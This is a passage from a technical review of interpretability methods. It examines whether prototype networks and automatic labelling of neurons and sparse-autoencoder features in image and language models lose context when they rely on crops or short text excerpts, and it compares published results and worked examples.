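which is 0 if the box stays in place and 1 if the old and new boxes don't overlap. For ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 bird species, the activation fell by 23.7% on average and the location change was 24.0%. The network's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. The drop at the original location may have been larger than 23.7%, because the benchmark uses the highest activation anywhere in the edited image, and that can be in a new place.

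These scores measure the size of an effect, not the share of prototypes that depend on context, so they aren't comparable to the 14% from CLIP. The scores also vary a lot between network designs. Sacha and colleagues tested three other prototype networks on the same birds, and ProtoPNet on photographs of cars. They then retrained each network with a method meant to reduce the misalignment.

| Network | Activation change | Location change | Activation change after retraining | Location change after retraining |
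|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds | 23.7% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 8.5% |
| TesNet, birds | 3.4% | 16.0% | 0.1% | 9.0% |
| ProtoPool, birds | 11.2% | 31.8% | 8.4% | 30.0% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 6.5% | 27.7% | 1.7% | 20.7% |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 28.4% | 35.3% | 1.3% | 12.5% |

The four bird networks share the same convolutional design, so the size of the receptive field can't explain the differences between them. Sacha and colleagues think TesNet does well because it calculates similarity differently. ProtoPNet's similarity formula is very steep near the prototype. With $\eta = 0.0001$, increasing the distance from 0.01 to 0.05 lowers the similarity from 4.6 to 3.0, a drop of about a third. Part of ProtoPNet's high score could therefore come from the scale of its similarity formula. The receptive field does seem to matter when the convolutional network changes. With VGG16, which Sacha and colleagues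 describe as having a narrower field, ProtoPNet's activation change on birds was only 7.0%.

### Why adversarial edits give something close to a worst case

In an adversarial edit like this, someone chooses every pixel change to do as much damage as possible. Ordinary background changes aren't chosen that way, and their effects can be very different.

Take an invented example in which 40,000 pixels lie outside the box and each has a tiny effect on the activation. Changing one pixel by 0.1 raises or lowers the activation by 0.0001. If the changes have random directions, most of them cancel out, and the typical total effect is

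$$0.0001 \times \sqrt{40{,}000} = 0.02.$$

If every change lowers the activation, the effects add up to $0.0001 \times 40{,}000 = 4$. For a prototype with an activation of 8, that is a drop of 50% instead of 0.25%, even though the pixels change by the same amount in both cases.

A drop of 23.7% therefore shows that pixels outside the box can affect the prototype. It doesn't mean that about a quarter of the activation normally comes from there, or that the surroundings contain an object that a label should mention. The edit may work only because many image networks are sensitive to faint noise.

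The figure isn't an upper limit either, because the search can miss the most damaging edit and the benchmark limits how much each image can change. Replacing a whole background, or removing the cows from a field, changes the picture far more and could lower an activation further. Estimating the typical effect would require realistic changes chosen without regard to their effect on the network.

### Training the dependence away

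Sacha and colleagues' retraining method has two parts. The first passes each training image through the network twice, once as it is and once with everything outside a prototype's highlighted region blacked out. It then penalises the difference between the two similarity maps:

$$L_{\mathrm{align}} = \lVert s - \bar{s} \rVert_2.$$

A network can lower this penalty by making the prototype rely on the region's contents. The second part covers one to six random rectangles with grey or random noise in half of the training images, which discourages prototypes from relying on distant parts of the image.

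For ProtoPNet on birds, the covering rectangles alone reduced the activation change from 23.7% to 5.0%. A strong penalty alone reduced it to 2.9%, but accuracy fell from 76.4% to about 73%. Together they reduced it to the 1.7% shown in the table, with accuracy at 76.5%. The location change fell below 10% only when both were used. ProtoPool barely improved under any combination. The second pass through the network lengthens training by about 40% on average.

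The method retrains the network to make its boxes more accurate. This helps someone who is building a classifier and wants trustworthy explanations from it, but not someone who wants to understand a finished encoder such as CLIP, because retraining would produce a different encoder with different features. The method would also penalise a prototype for "grass with animals nearby", even if that combination was useful for recognising a scene.

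### Limiting what a prototype can depend on

Two other papers on prototype networks limit the size of the receptive field. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) argues that the usual method of drawing boxes ignores the receptive field, so the box can end up on a more or less arbitrary area. It calculates the field exactly and restricts its size, so that the box covers the pixels that can affect the match. The field has to be large enough to contain a recognisable part of an object and small enough to be informative. *This actually looks like that* (2024) makes the same criticism of ProtoPNet's crops and says it should also apply to the many designs based on ProtoPNet. It uses a convolutional network with a small receptive field and tests it on medical scans.

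A small receptive field makes it practical to show everything that a match depends on, but it prevents the network from using features that combine distant parts of an image. This choice isn't available with standard vision transformers. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) leaves the networks unchanged and changes how matches are displayed. It rejects enlarged similarity maps, because using them assumes that the network preserves spatial information, and instead traces each match back to the input.

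The older problem has also returned in newer encoders. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) trained several prototype networks on top of DINOv2. In the two examples it shows for plain ProtoPNet, the most active areas are scattered over the background and lie mostly outside the object. The prototypes might have learned to recognise typical backgrounds, which would be a fault in the classifier, or they might be matching background tokens that carry information about the object, as the Elsewhere features do. These explanations call for different labels, but the heat map would be the same for both.

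## Do image features get wrong labels from crops, and do full images do better?

A feature can depend on its surroundings and still get a correct label from a crop, because the crop may be wide enough to include the relevant context or the explainer may guess it. We therefore have to check the labels to find out whether crops make them wrong. Researchers have published examples of poor labels from both crops and full images, but they chose these examples as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate.

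### Four labelling systems from 2022 to 2024

For MILAN, the labelling system from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, three annotators described each of about 20,000 neurons, and a captioning model learned to imitate them. For a new neuron, MILAN searches for the description $d$ with the highest value of

$$\log p(d \mid E) - 0.2\,\log p(d).$$

Here $p(d \mid E)$ is the probability that an annotator would write $d$ after seeing the exemplars $E$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that they would write it regardless of the neuron. The second term penalises common descriptions, so MILAN favours specific labels.

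This preference probably wouldn't correct the grass neuron's label. Suppose "grass" has a probability of 30% given the exemplars and 2% overall, while "grass near animals" has a probability of 0.1% given the exemplars and 0.0001% overall. With natural logarithms, "grass" scores −0.4 and "grass near animals" scores −4.1. The longer label is far more distinctive, but it scores lower because annotators who describe only the marked regions almost never write it.

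*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels neurons from whole images, ignoring where in the image the neuron fires. It uses CLIP to score every image against 20,000 common English words. It then records the neuron's mean activation on each image and picks the word that best fits the strongly activating images, penalizing words that fit most images. For the grass neuron, "grazing" or "cow" might beat "grass", because "grass" also fits many lawns that don't activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that their system sometimes gives a neuron a label that is too high-level.

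*Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) presents FALCON, a method that returns to using crops. FALCON cuts out the part of each strongly activating image that a gradient heat map highlights, then uses CLIP to find the five best-matching captions in a collection of 400 million. It scores each word in those captions by how well the captions containing it match the crops. For one feature that responds to a breed of dog with a corded coat, the top words were "white", "dog", "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded".

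FALCON then looks for contrast images, which barely activate this feature but resemble the strongly activating images in every other feature. It deletes any word that also describes the contrast images, in this case "white" and "dog".

A gradient heat map might seem likely to include the animals that the grass neuron needs. But Kalibhat and colleagues mainly study features at the end of the network, and in the convolutional networks they use, each of these is the average of one activation map $A_i$ over $N$ positions:

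$$h_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} A_i(p).$$

The gradient of $h_i$ is $1/N$ at every position of its own map and zero on every other map. If the heat map comes from this last convolutional layer, as it usually does, it is the same as the activation map, and the crop shows grass.

The contrast step could make the label worse. FALCON leaves the contrast images uncropped, so an empty lawn among them would add "grass" to the list of words to delete. "Cow" could not replace it, because the candidate words come only from the crops.

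Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, used both full images and crops in a system called Describe-and-Dissect. The system captions the images or crops that activate a neuron most, then uses a language model to condense the captions into five candidate labels. It selects one by testing the neuron on generated images.

| System | What it looks at | How it makes a label |
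|---|---|---|
| MILAN | Marked regions of 15 images | A captioning model trained on human descriptions |
| CLIP-Dissect | Whole images | A choice from a word list |
| FALCON | Crops of strong images, whole weak images | Words from matching captions |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Whole images and crops together | Captions condensed by a language model |

Bai and colleagues reasonably argue that FALCON's reliance on crops restricts it to local concepts, but they incorrectly write that Kalibhat and colleagues noted this themselves. The limitations Kalibhat and colleagues list are that FALCON needs a vision-language model that covers the subject matter and that its use outside images is an open question. They present cropping as a strength because it lets them break an image into parts and label each part separately.

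### Tests with known answers

The final layer of a classifier has one neuron for each class, so each neuron's correct label is its class name. Oikarinen and Weng used this to score labels for a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, by their similarity to the class names, where 1 is a perfect match. MILAN, which relied least on full images, scored 0.708, and CLIP-Dissect, which relied on them most, scored 0.790. Describe-and-Dissect, which was between the two in its use of full images, later scored 0.760 on the same network.

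That ordering is weak evidence about the effect of crops, because the systems differ in almost everything else. Bai and colleagues left CLIP-Dissect out of their own comparison because its word list can contain the class name or something close to it. They also found that changing one component can shift the score by more than the whole gap between systems. In a trial on 26 final-layer neurons, replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 Turbo as the model that condenses the captions raised the similarity from 0.638 to 0.761, with the images unchanged.

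Oikarinen and Weng also tested CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection on the same images with the same word list. Network Dissection compares active regions with outlines people have drawn around objects. On 267 neurons that each stand for a type of scene, CLIP-Dissect chose the right word 58.1% of the time, and Network Dissection did so 43.8% of the time. But a scene name such as "kitchen" describes a whole picture, so the test suits a method that looks at whole pictures. The test also doesn't include anything like the grass neuron.

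### "Blue" and "aquatic"

Bai and colleagues give two examples in which crops alone produced a worse description. For neuron 64 in layer 1 of a ResNet-50, the crops suggested only "blue", while the full images suggested "aquatic". For neuron 120 in layer 3, the crops were so small that the captioning model described them wrongly, and two full images made the concept "canine" easier to see.

In the first example, "blue" may well be the better label. Layer 1 comes early in the network, after a filter 7 pixels wide, a pooling step and three filters of width 3. The formula for the theoretical receptive field gives

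$$1 + 6 + (2 \times 2) + 3 \times (2 \times 4) = 35 \text{ pixels}.$$

The network's images are normally 224 pixels wide, so each of the neuron's activations depends on about 2% of the picture. An activation could reflect a watery texture, but not a fish on the other side of the image. Describe-and-Dissect ranks images by mean activation, which favours pictures that are blue all over, many of which are underwater photographs. The label "Aquatic" could therefore describe where blue tends to appear.

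The "canine" example is more convincing, since by layer 3 the theoretical receptive field is wider than the whole image, but the reported problem is that the captioning model couldn't recognise the fragments. A patch of fur may contain everything the neuron responds to and still be too small for anyone to identify as a dog. A slightly wider crop might have been enough. The example shows that surroundings can help an explainer recognise what is in the crop. Showing that the neuron itself needs them would require changing the surroundings and measuring the activation.

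### Running the network again on each crop

Before passing any crops to the captioning model, Describe-and-Dissect runs the network on each one as a separate image and ranks the crops together with the full images. This could protect against context loss. A crop of bare grass would barely activate the grass neuron, so it might drop out of the ranking and leave only full images with animals in them.

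How well this works depends on how the system turns an activation map into a single score. It takes the mean over all positions, and a crop has an advantage there because the inactive parts of the picture are gone. Suppose a neuron fires with activation $a$ over a fraction $p$ of the full image and is silent elsewhere. The full image scores $pa$. If the crop contains only the active region, and a share $C$ of the activation depends on the missing context, the crop scores $(1-C)a$. It therefore outranks its own full image whenever

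$$C < 1 - p.$$

The grass neuron's activation fell from 8 to 1 without animals, so $C = 0.875$. If the grass fills 30% of the photograph, the full image scores 2.4 and the crop scores 1, so the full image ranks higher. If the grass fills only 10%, the full image scores 0.8 and the crop still scores 1. The crop then ranks higher despite losing seven-eighths of the activation, and the captioning model receives an image of bare grass. The safeguard is weakest for small active regions, whose crops are also the most likely to leave out something important.

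Rescaling crops can also change how a neuron responds. Image networks normally take pictures of a fixed size, and enlarging a small crop to that size makes each blade of grass several times thicker. A neuron tuned to fine texture might stop responding for that reason alone, so a crop could drop out of the ranking because of missing context or the change of scale. Bai and colleagues don't report how many crops drop out or why.

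### Irrelevant surroundings in the label

When Bai and colleagues removed the crops from their system, the captions described objects that had little to do with the neuron. The project's web page, *Describe-and-Dissect*, shows this for neuron 475 in layer 3, where adding crops removed unrelated candidate labels. Ferrando and colleagues found the same contextual bias when a feature for branches got a label about a bird. Bai and colleagues had people rate the effect of some other parts of their system, but they offer only selected examples for the effect of the crops.

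*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes similar errors. A neuron for cartons can get the label "cat" because cats often sit in cartons, and a neuron for spiderwebs can get the label "spider".

MILAN sometimes describes the context of a marked image region instead of the region itself, despite its masks. Hernandez and colleagues list as one such failure a neuron whose marked regions contain spectators. A person described them as "the crowd", but MILAN's description was "Athletes".

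The way MILAN applies its masks makes this possible. An image encoder first processes the whole picture, and MILAN then adds up the encoder's outputs inside the marked region:

$$v = \sum_{p} m(p)\,g(p).$$

Here $g(p)$ is the encoder's output at position $p$, and the mask $m(p)$ is close to 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. The mask limits which positions MILAN uses, but $g(p)$ has a wide receptive field, so the encoder's output for a spectator can still carry information about the players on the field.

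The label "athletes" might be correct. The neuron comes from DINO, a vision transformer, so it could fire on spectators because there are athletes in front of them. The annotators had instructions to describe only the marked regions, so "the crowd" is the expected answer whatever the neuron depends on. "Athletes" describes the marked region poorly, but finding out whether it also describes the neuron poorly would take a test with crowds at concerts or political rallies.

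### Contrast images as a remedy

Bouanani and colleagues keep the full images and try to remove irrelevant content by comparing them with similar images. For each strongly activating image, they find the most similar image on which the neuron's activation is below average. They give a vision-language model, which reads images and writes text, a grid of the strongly activating images and a grid of these contrast images, and ask what only the first grid contains. For the carton neuron, contrast images of cats without cartons rule out "cat" as the label. They report that this method produces more specific and more faithful labels than using strongly activating images alone, for both neurons and SAE features.

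They also use the contrast images when choosing among finished labels. Let $\phi^+$ be CLIP's representation of a strong image and $\phi^-$ that of its contrast image, both scaled to length one. They subtract part of what the two have in common:

$$v = \phi^+ - \gamma\,\langle \phi^+, \phi^- \rangle\,\phi^-.$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much to remove. They average $v$ over the image pairs, giving more weight to stronger activations, and choose the label whose CLIP representation is closest to the result. They prefer this to FALCON's method of deleting whole words, because a word can be partly relevant.

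The grass neuron would be harder to label than the carton neuron because its label needs both grass and an animal. Suppose CLIP represents a cow on grass as an equal mix of a grass direction and an animal direction, at right angles. If every contrast image is an empty lawn and $\gamma = 1$, the subtraction removes the grass and leaves only the animal. The label becomes "cow", which is as incomplete as "grass". If half of the contrast images show lawns and the other half show cows on sand, the average keeps equal amounts of grass and animal. The result therefore depends on which near misses are in the dataset.

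### Vision-language models as explainers

Newer studies usually have a general vision-language model write the labels. In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (2024), Zhang, Shen and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter model label the SAE features of an 8-billion-parameter model from the regions where those features were active. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), the labelling model receives five images modulated by the neuron's activation, their accompanying text, and an activation from 0 to 10 for each text token. It is prompted to look at the parts where the neuron activates.

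Some prompts repeat the restriction that MILAN's annotators worked under. Liao and colleagues show their explainer each image twice, first whole and then masked, but instruct it that the analysis "should consider only the highlighted regions". They also instruct it to give no description if it sees only a few scattered spots. This avoids some bad labels, but it could also leave out features that fire on scattered background patches while storing information about the whole image.

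In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) divide the image into a grid, caption each square separately, and give a language model the captions with the feature's activation in each square. For the grass neuron, the input might include "green grass, 9" next to "brown cow, 0". This covers both the grass and the cow, but a model looking for what the high-scoring squares share could take the zero as a sign that cows don't matter. Chiaburu and colleagues say that the size of the squares strongly affects how good the explanations are. Larger squares would put the cow and the grass in the same caption more often.

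*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It labels each feature from up to five samples of image and text, once with plain images and once with added heat maps from the attention head most relevant to the feature. A model then uses the label to predict which new samples activate the feature. In early results, the heat maps typically raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, by about 0.2. This large gain suggests that explainers produce better labels when the relevant region is marked. However, both versions keep the full image, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of removing the rest of the image. The heat maps also show attention, which can highlight a different place from the feature's own activation.

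Gu and colleagues also show full images with the active regions marked. They found that an explainer loses some information when it puts the evidence into words. In their two-image test, written labels alone gave 62.8% accuracy for features of the DINOv3 encoder on bird photographs, compared with 66.3% for the marked images. The gap was larger on car photographs, at 61.5% compared with 67.4%. A label written from a full image can therefore still leave out the right evidence.

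Gu and colleagues' benchmark doesn't test labels on the features that matter most here, because they excluded every feature with more than 20% of its activation on the background, meaning outside a box around the main object. If the animal is the main object, the grass neuron fires mostly outside the box and would be excluded. The "Elsewhere" features would be excluded too. Yet when Gu and colleagues traced one class-token feature back to the image patches, the patch feature that influenced it most was an Elsewhere feature.

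*AnyBottle* (2026) uses an agent, a model that can run small experiments on a neuron before writing a label. Its prompt tells the agent to consider, among other things, whether the concept needs the surrounding scene or whether the neuron also fires on the object when cropped out of it. The agent can edit images and measure the activation, so it doesn't have to judge from the exemplars alone.

### The missing experiment

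None of these studies shows the same explainer each feature both as crops and as full images, then scores the labels against a known answer. Bai and colleagues came close when they removed the crops from their system, but they compared full images with a mixture of full images and crops, and didn't score the result. They also caution that the choice of images, and whether to highlight the active region, can change how labelling methods compare.

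Researchers could get known labels by building artificial features from images in which people have already outlined every object. Known labels for final-layer neurons wouldn't work, because each of those neurons responds to a whole picture. One artificial feature could have an activation of 8 on grass if the image contains an animal and 1 if it doesn't, while another could have an activation of 8 on any grass. The explainer sees only images and activation maps, so the features don't have to come from a real network, and their correct labels are known exactly. Artificial features would be tidier than real ones, so the test would also need some real features whose dependence on context researchers had measured separately.

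The experiment would show the explainer each feature's images as crops, as full images with the active region marked, and as plain full images, with the same prompt wording each time. The scoring should record separately whether the label names what the feature fires on, whether it names the condition the surroundings must meet, and whether it adds something irrelevant, because a single accuracy figure would not distinguish context loss from contextual bias. With 200 features of each kind, the 95% margin of error on an error rate would be at most about 7 percentage points.

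The best choice would also depend on how common context-dependent features are. Let $q$ be their share of all features. Suppose full images lower the rate of wrong labels among them by $r$ but raise it among the other features by $s$. Full images then produce fewer wrong labels overall only if

$$q\,r > (1-q)\,s.$$

Han and colleagues counted a share $q = 0.14$ of features at layer 22 of CLIP as non-local. If full images prevent wrong labels for 60% of these, they still do more harm than good if they cause wrong labels for more than about 10% of the remaining features. With $q = 0.3$, the limit rises to about 26%. In CLIP's earliest layers, where Han and colleagues found very few non-local features, even a little contextual bias could make full images the worse choice.

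## Do short text excerpts hide context in language models too?

Researchers label text features much as they label image features, but the crops are short excerpts around the tokens where a feature fires most strongly. Because researchers mark the active tokens and leave the neighbouring ones readable, a text crop usually shows more of the surroundings than a masked image does, though it still leaves out everything before the excerpt.

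### How much text the model and the explainer read

A text pipeline can remove context when it limits the model's input, and again when it shortens that input for the explainer. Text missing from the model's input can't affect the activation, so a feature that depends on it doesn't activate and gets no label, or gets one based on weaker activations. Context loss in the strict sense happens at the second step, when the excerpt given to the explainer leaves out earlier text that the model used.

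Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. They ran GPT-2 XL on about 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each, although it can read 1,024. According to EleutherAI, a research group, GPT-4 received the tokens one per line, each followed by its activation. GPT-4 could therefore see all the text that had influenced the neuron, but the short excerpts limited which neurons could show their usual behaviour.

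In the later pipeline, the explainer gets much less context for each activation than the model does. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, run the model on pieces of 256 tokens but show the explainer 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed after each excerpt. An active token can be anywhere in its excerpt, so the explainer may see anywhere from 0 to 31 of the tokens before it. They expect their pipeline to do badly on features that are active over longer stretches, and they leave "long-range" features for future work.

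Many researchers look up labels on Neuronpedia, a website with dashboards for a very large number of features. The dashboard for one SAE feature in GPT-2 Small, labelled "words related to the concept of 'crop' or 'cropping'", uses 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each. The model can read 1,024 tokens, but no token in these prompts has more than 127 before it, and the average is about 64. The SAE's own context size is also 128, so it could not have learned a feature that appears only after several hundred tokens. Two of the labelling methods that Neuronpedia offers show the explainer 24 tokens around the strongest activation. If half of those come before it, the explainer sees about 12 tokens that could have influenced that activation.

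In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) use Neuronpedia's stored examples to check its labels. They cut a window of up to 18 tokens on each side of the strongest activation and show it to a model that judges the label.

| Source | Tokens the model reads | Tokens shown per excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | 64 | 64 |
| Paulo and colleagues | 256 | 32 |
| Neuronpedia | 128 on the GPT-2 Small dashboard | 24 in two current methods |
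| Meng and colleagues | Set by Neuronpedia | Up to 37 |

Paulo and colleagues also report how many features never fire when the model reads shorter pieces of text. The SAE they studied has 131,000 features per layer and was trained on 1,024-token pieces. On a sample of 10 million tokens, 15% of its features never fired with 256-token pieces, compared with 5% with 1,024-token pieces. But when they kept the 256-token pieces and switched to text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired. Most of the features that hadn't fired therefore needed different text more than longer text. The 1% isn't an upper limit on how many features depend on distant text, because a feature that fires even once in the sample isn't counted, and it could still behave quite differently with more context.

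### Do longer excerpts give better labels?

Paulo and colleagues tested this on roughly 500 features. They showed the explainer excerpts of 16, 32 or 64 tokens and graded its labels with three scores, on which a random label gets about 0.51. Fuzzing tests whether a label picks out the right tokens, detection tests whether it picks out the right excerpts, and embedding measures how similar the label is in meaning to the excerpts. The median scores barely changed with excerpt length.

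| Excerpt length | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 32 tokens | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 64 tokens | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Longer excerpts were, if anything, slightly worse, possibly because they give the explainer more irrelevant words to sort through, as full images do. For a typical feature, 32 tokens therefore seems to be enough.

The test is much weaker evidence about features that depend on distant text. Even 64 tokens is only a quarter of the model's input. A median over all features can also hide a gain in a small group: if 5% of features improved by 0.2 and the rest stayed the same, the mean would rise by 0.01 but the median might not move. If the scoring excerpts are as short as the labelling excerpts, they lack the same evidence. There seems to be no published test of excerpt length on features that researchers had already found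 to depend on distant text.

Cost is one reason for the gap. Forty 32-token excerpts total 1,280 tokens per feature, while forty full 256-token pieces would total 10,240. Paulo and colleagues say that with longer excerpts, they would have to either show fewer examples or pay for a stronger explainer. Their short excerpts keep the price at about $200 per million features.

Studies of next-token prediction give a rough idea of how much text a model uses. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, gave language models progressively more of the preceding text and measured how well they predicted the next token. For most parts of speech, GPT-J's predictions stopped improving much after 16 to 64 tokens. Names, however, were the hardest words to predict from short contexts, but became easier than ordinary nouns at 162 tokens and kept getting easier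 after that.

One of Cífka and Liutkus's examples comes from a Harry Potter novel, where a dinner guest turns out to be "mortally afraid of birds". The words "owl" and "swoop" were among those that helped the models most in predicting "birds", and "owl" appears nearly 50 words earlier. If a feature fired on "of" because the model was predicting a bird, a 24-token excerpt would include "mortally afraid" but leave out "owl". They measured predictions, not individual features, and used only eight documents, so we can't tell from their results how many features work like this.

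### Neurons that track the kind of text

The most thoroughly tested context-dependent text features respond to a property of the whole passage. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for them in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They averaged each neuron's activation over a passage and trained a simple classifier to recognise the type of passage from a single neuron's average. They found neurons that respond to French text, code in the programming language Go and US patent documents.

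The averages alone could not show that a "French" neuron responds to French in general, since a neuron that fires only on French nouns would also have a high average. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recorded the activation on every token and compared the same token in different kinds of text, which is close to a direct test of context dependence. For example, many programming languages use the word "return", but one neuron in the seventh layer of a model with a billion parameters fires on it only in Go code.

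They also set individual neurons to zero and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. In the smallest model, removing the French neuron raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% on average and left other text almost unaffected. In the largest model, removing one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%, perhaps because its computation is spread over more than 40 times as many neurons.

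A short excerpt would do little harm to the French neuron's label, because almost any few words of French are recognisable as French. The Go neuron is harder to label from short excerpts. An explainer familiar with Go would recognise the language from "return nil, err", but "return x" could come from several languages. The explainer might then write "the keyword return", which fits every exemplar but also predicts activations in Python and JavaScript.

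Sometimes the evidence a neuron responds to is so spread out that a short excerpt contains very little of it. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) found such neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. One responds to Commonwealth English. Words such as "colour", "Labour" and "whilst" raise its activation, while "color", "gotten" and "Texas" lower it.

The neuron gets this information from six attention heads that spread their attention widely over the preceding text. Gibson approximates their joint effect on neuron $j$ as

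$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{pos}_i \cdot \mathrm{contribution}_j(x_i),$$

where $\mathrm{pos}_i$ is the weight that the heads give to position $i$, and the second term is the amount by which the token there, $x_i$, pushes the neuron up or down. The heads thus calculate something like a running average of how British the text is. If the weights were equal over 512 tokens, the 12 tokens just before the firing token would supply about 2% of the total. The real weights decline slowly with distance, so nearby tokens count for somewhat more.

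To test the approximation, Gibson replaced the token at each position with "the", left the earlier text unchanged and compared the formula's output with what the six heads sent to the neuron. Over 1,000 texts, the median correlation across neurons was 0.95. Because the token was always "the", differences in the neuron's input had to come from the token's position and the surrounding text. Gibson measured the six heads' contribution, not the neuron's final activation, which also depends on the current token.

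Suppose, for illustration, that a distinctively British word occurs once in every 200 tokens. A 24-token excerpt then has about an 11% chance of containing one, so an explainer shown ten excerpts would see about one with a British word. Among forty excerpts of 32 tokens, about six would contain one, which a careful explainer might notice. Strongly activating texts probably contain more such words, but the label could still depend on a few that happen to fall near the peak.

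### Features that depend on something earlier in the text

Attention layers pass information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the features of SAEs trained on their outputs are obvious candidates for context loss. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained such SAEs on several models, inspected 30 random features in each layer, and repeatedly found three families that carry earlier information forward. Local context features respond to properties such as the current sentence being a question, high-level context features respond to a broader property of the text, and induction features respond to a repetition.

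Induction features are the easiest to mislabel from an excerpt. They fire when the current token has appeared before and the model predicts the same continuation. If a text mentions a "chess board" and the word "chess" appears again 100 tokens later, a feature for "'board' comes next by induction" could fire on the second "chess". A 24-token excerpt around the second "chess" would leave out the first, so the explainer might write "words before 'board'". That label predicts that the feature also fires on the first "chess", where it should not because there is nothing to repeat yet. The study found hundreds of induction features, each tied to a particular next token, but the people interpreting them knew to look for repetition, so the study doesn't show how often an automatic explainer would miss it.

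Other features depend on a count. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model tracks how many characters have passed since the last line break, and different features fire over different ranges of that count. Suppose one fires at around 60 characters. At four characters per token, the break is about 15 tokens back, just outside an excerpt that shows 12 earlier tokens, so the explainer would see words that look random. Even if the excerpts included the break, the explainer would have to count the characters after it in each one, and a prompt about shared meaning gives it no reason to do that.

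Another group of features is active on a large share of all tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and colleagues argue against the common suspicion among researchers that these dense features are a by-product of SAE training. When they removed the directions that dense features occupy from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained, few new dense features appeared. Some dense features track a token's position in the text. Others, which they call context-binding features, track an idea in the current passage, and that idea can differ between passages. Forty excerpts from forty documents show such a feature poorly, because each shows a different meaning and the set looks polysemantic. An explainer would have a better chance with several long passages, each showing where the feature turns on and off.

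### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Top exemplars can be misleading in text too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked at the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, an older language model that reads text in both directions. A neuron's top sentences in one dataset often seemed to share a simple concept, but its top sentences in another dataset could suggest a different one. The researchers traced this illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

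The part about datasets is a sampling problem, not context loss. Showing more of each sentence would not solve it, because the missing evidence is in sentences that the dataset doesn't contain. Testing a label on several datasets, the recommended remedy for the illusion, might still expose some cases of context loss. For example, a "return" label based on Go code would fail on Python code.

Gurnee and colleagues found similar effects in Pythia. One early neuron in their smallest model fires on many unrelated word sequences. They first examined it on 300 million tokens, then on 10 billion tokens from the same source, where 16 of its top 20 examples showed a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who saw only those 20 would label the neuron as a detector of that fragment and miss the other sequences it fires on. Another neuron looked like a detector of hockey players'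 names when the dataset contained athletes, but on broader text it seemed to respond to Canadian things in general.

Gibson avoids the dataset problem by reading most of the evidence from the model's weights. The method needs one text for calibration, but Gibson could identify the Commonwealth English neuron from the tokens that would raise or lower its activation, even though the neuron didn't fire on that text. This also helps with context loss, because the list of influential tokens covers the whole vocabulary and doesn't depend on what falls inside an excerpt. So far the method works only for the first layer, where each token's contribution is still simple to calculate.

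### A filter that favours local labels

A pipeline can lose context through its choice of excerpts, but also by discarding correct labels that describe context, as the filter in *SAEVerbalizer* may do. Meng and colleagues train a language model to label an SAE feature from its direction alone, without example text. Training requires many features with reliable labels, which they take from Neuronpedia.

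Meng and colleagues first checked 200 random features of a 27-billion-parameter model by hand. For 155 of them, the top examples had no clear pattern. Of the other 45, 23 had accurate labels and 22 had inaccurate ones. Only 11.5% of the 200 had both a clear pattern and a good label, so some filtering was necessary. Context loss could explain some of the 155 incoherent features, since a feature that responds to distant context can fire on almost any word. But polysemantic features and noise would look the same, and Meng and colleagues don't report whether longer excerpts would have revealed a pattern.

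Their filter uses a language model as a judge in two stages, showing it up to 12 examples in the first and up to eight in the second. The judge gives one score from 1 to 5 for how consistently the marked tokens express the same thing, and another for how specific the label is. It also decides whether the label matches each example. To enter the training set, a label needs at least 4 on both scores in the second stage and a match on at least seven of the eight examples.

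Meng and colleagues instruct the judge to look for evidence in the marked tokens and the text before them. They add, "Do not reward explanations that describe only the whole sentence topic." They also tell the judge not to treat similar sentence topics as a sign that the activations are consistent.

These rules allow for some context. A label such as "'return' in Go code" could pass if the excerpts make the language clear, because it names a marked word and a nearby condition. A label for the patent neuron would be less likely to pass. The neuron might peak on "the" in one document, "wherein" in another and "said" in a third, and "patent text" describes what these passages have in common better than any property of the marked words. A judge who follows the rules closely could give this label a low consistency score because the words differ and a low specificity score because it names only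 the topic, and the filter would then remove a correct label.

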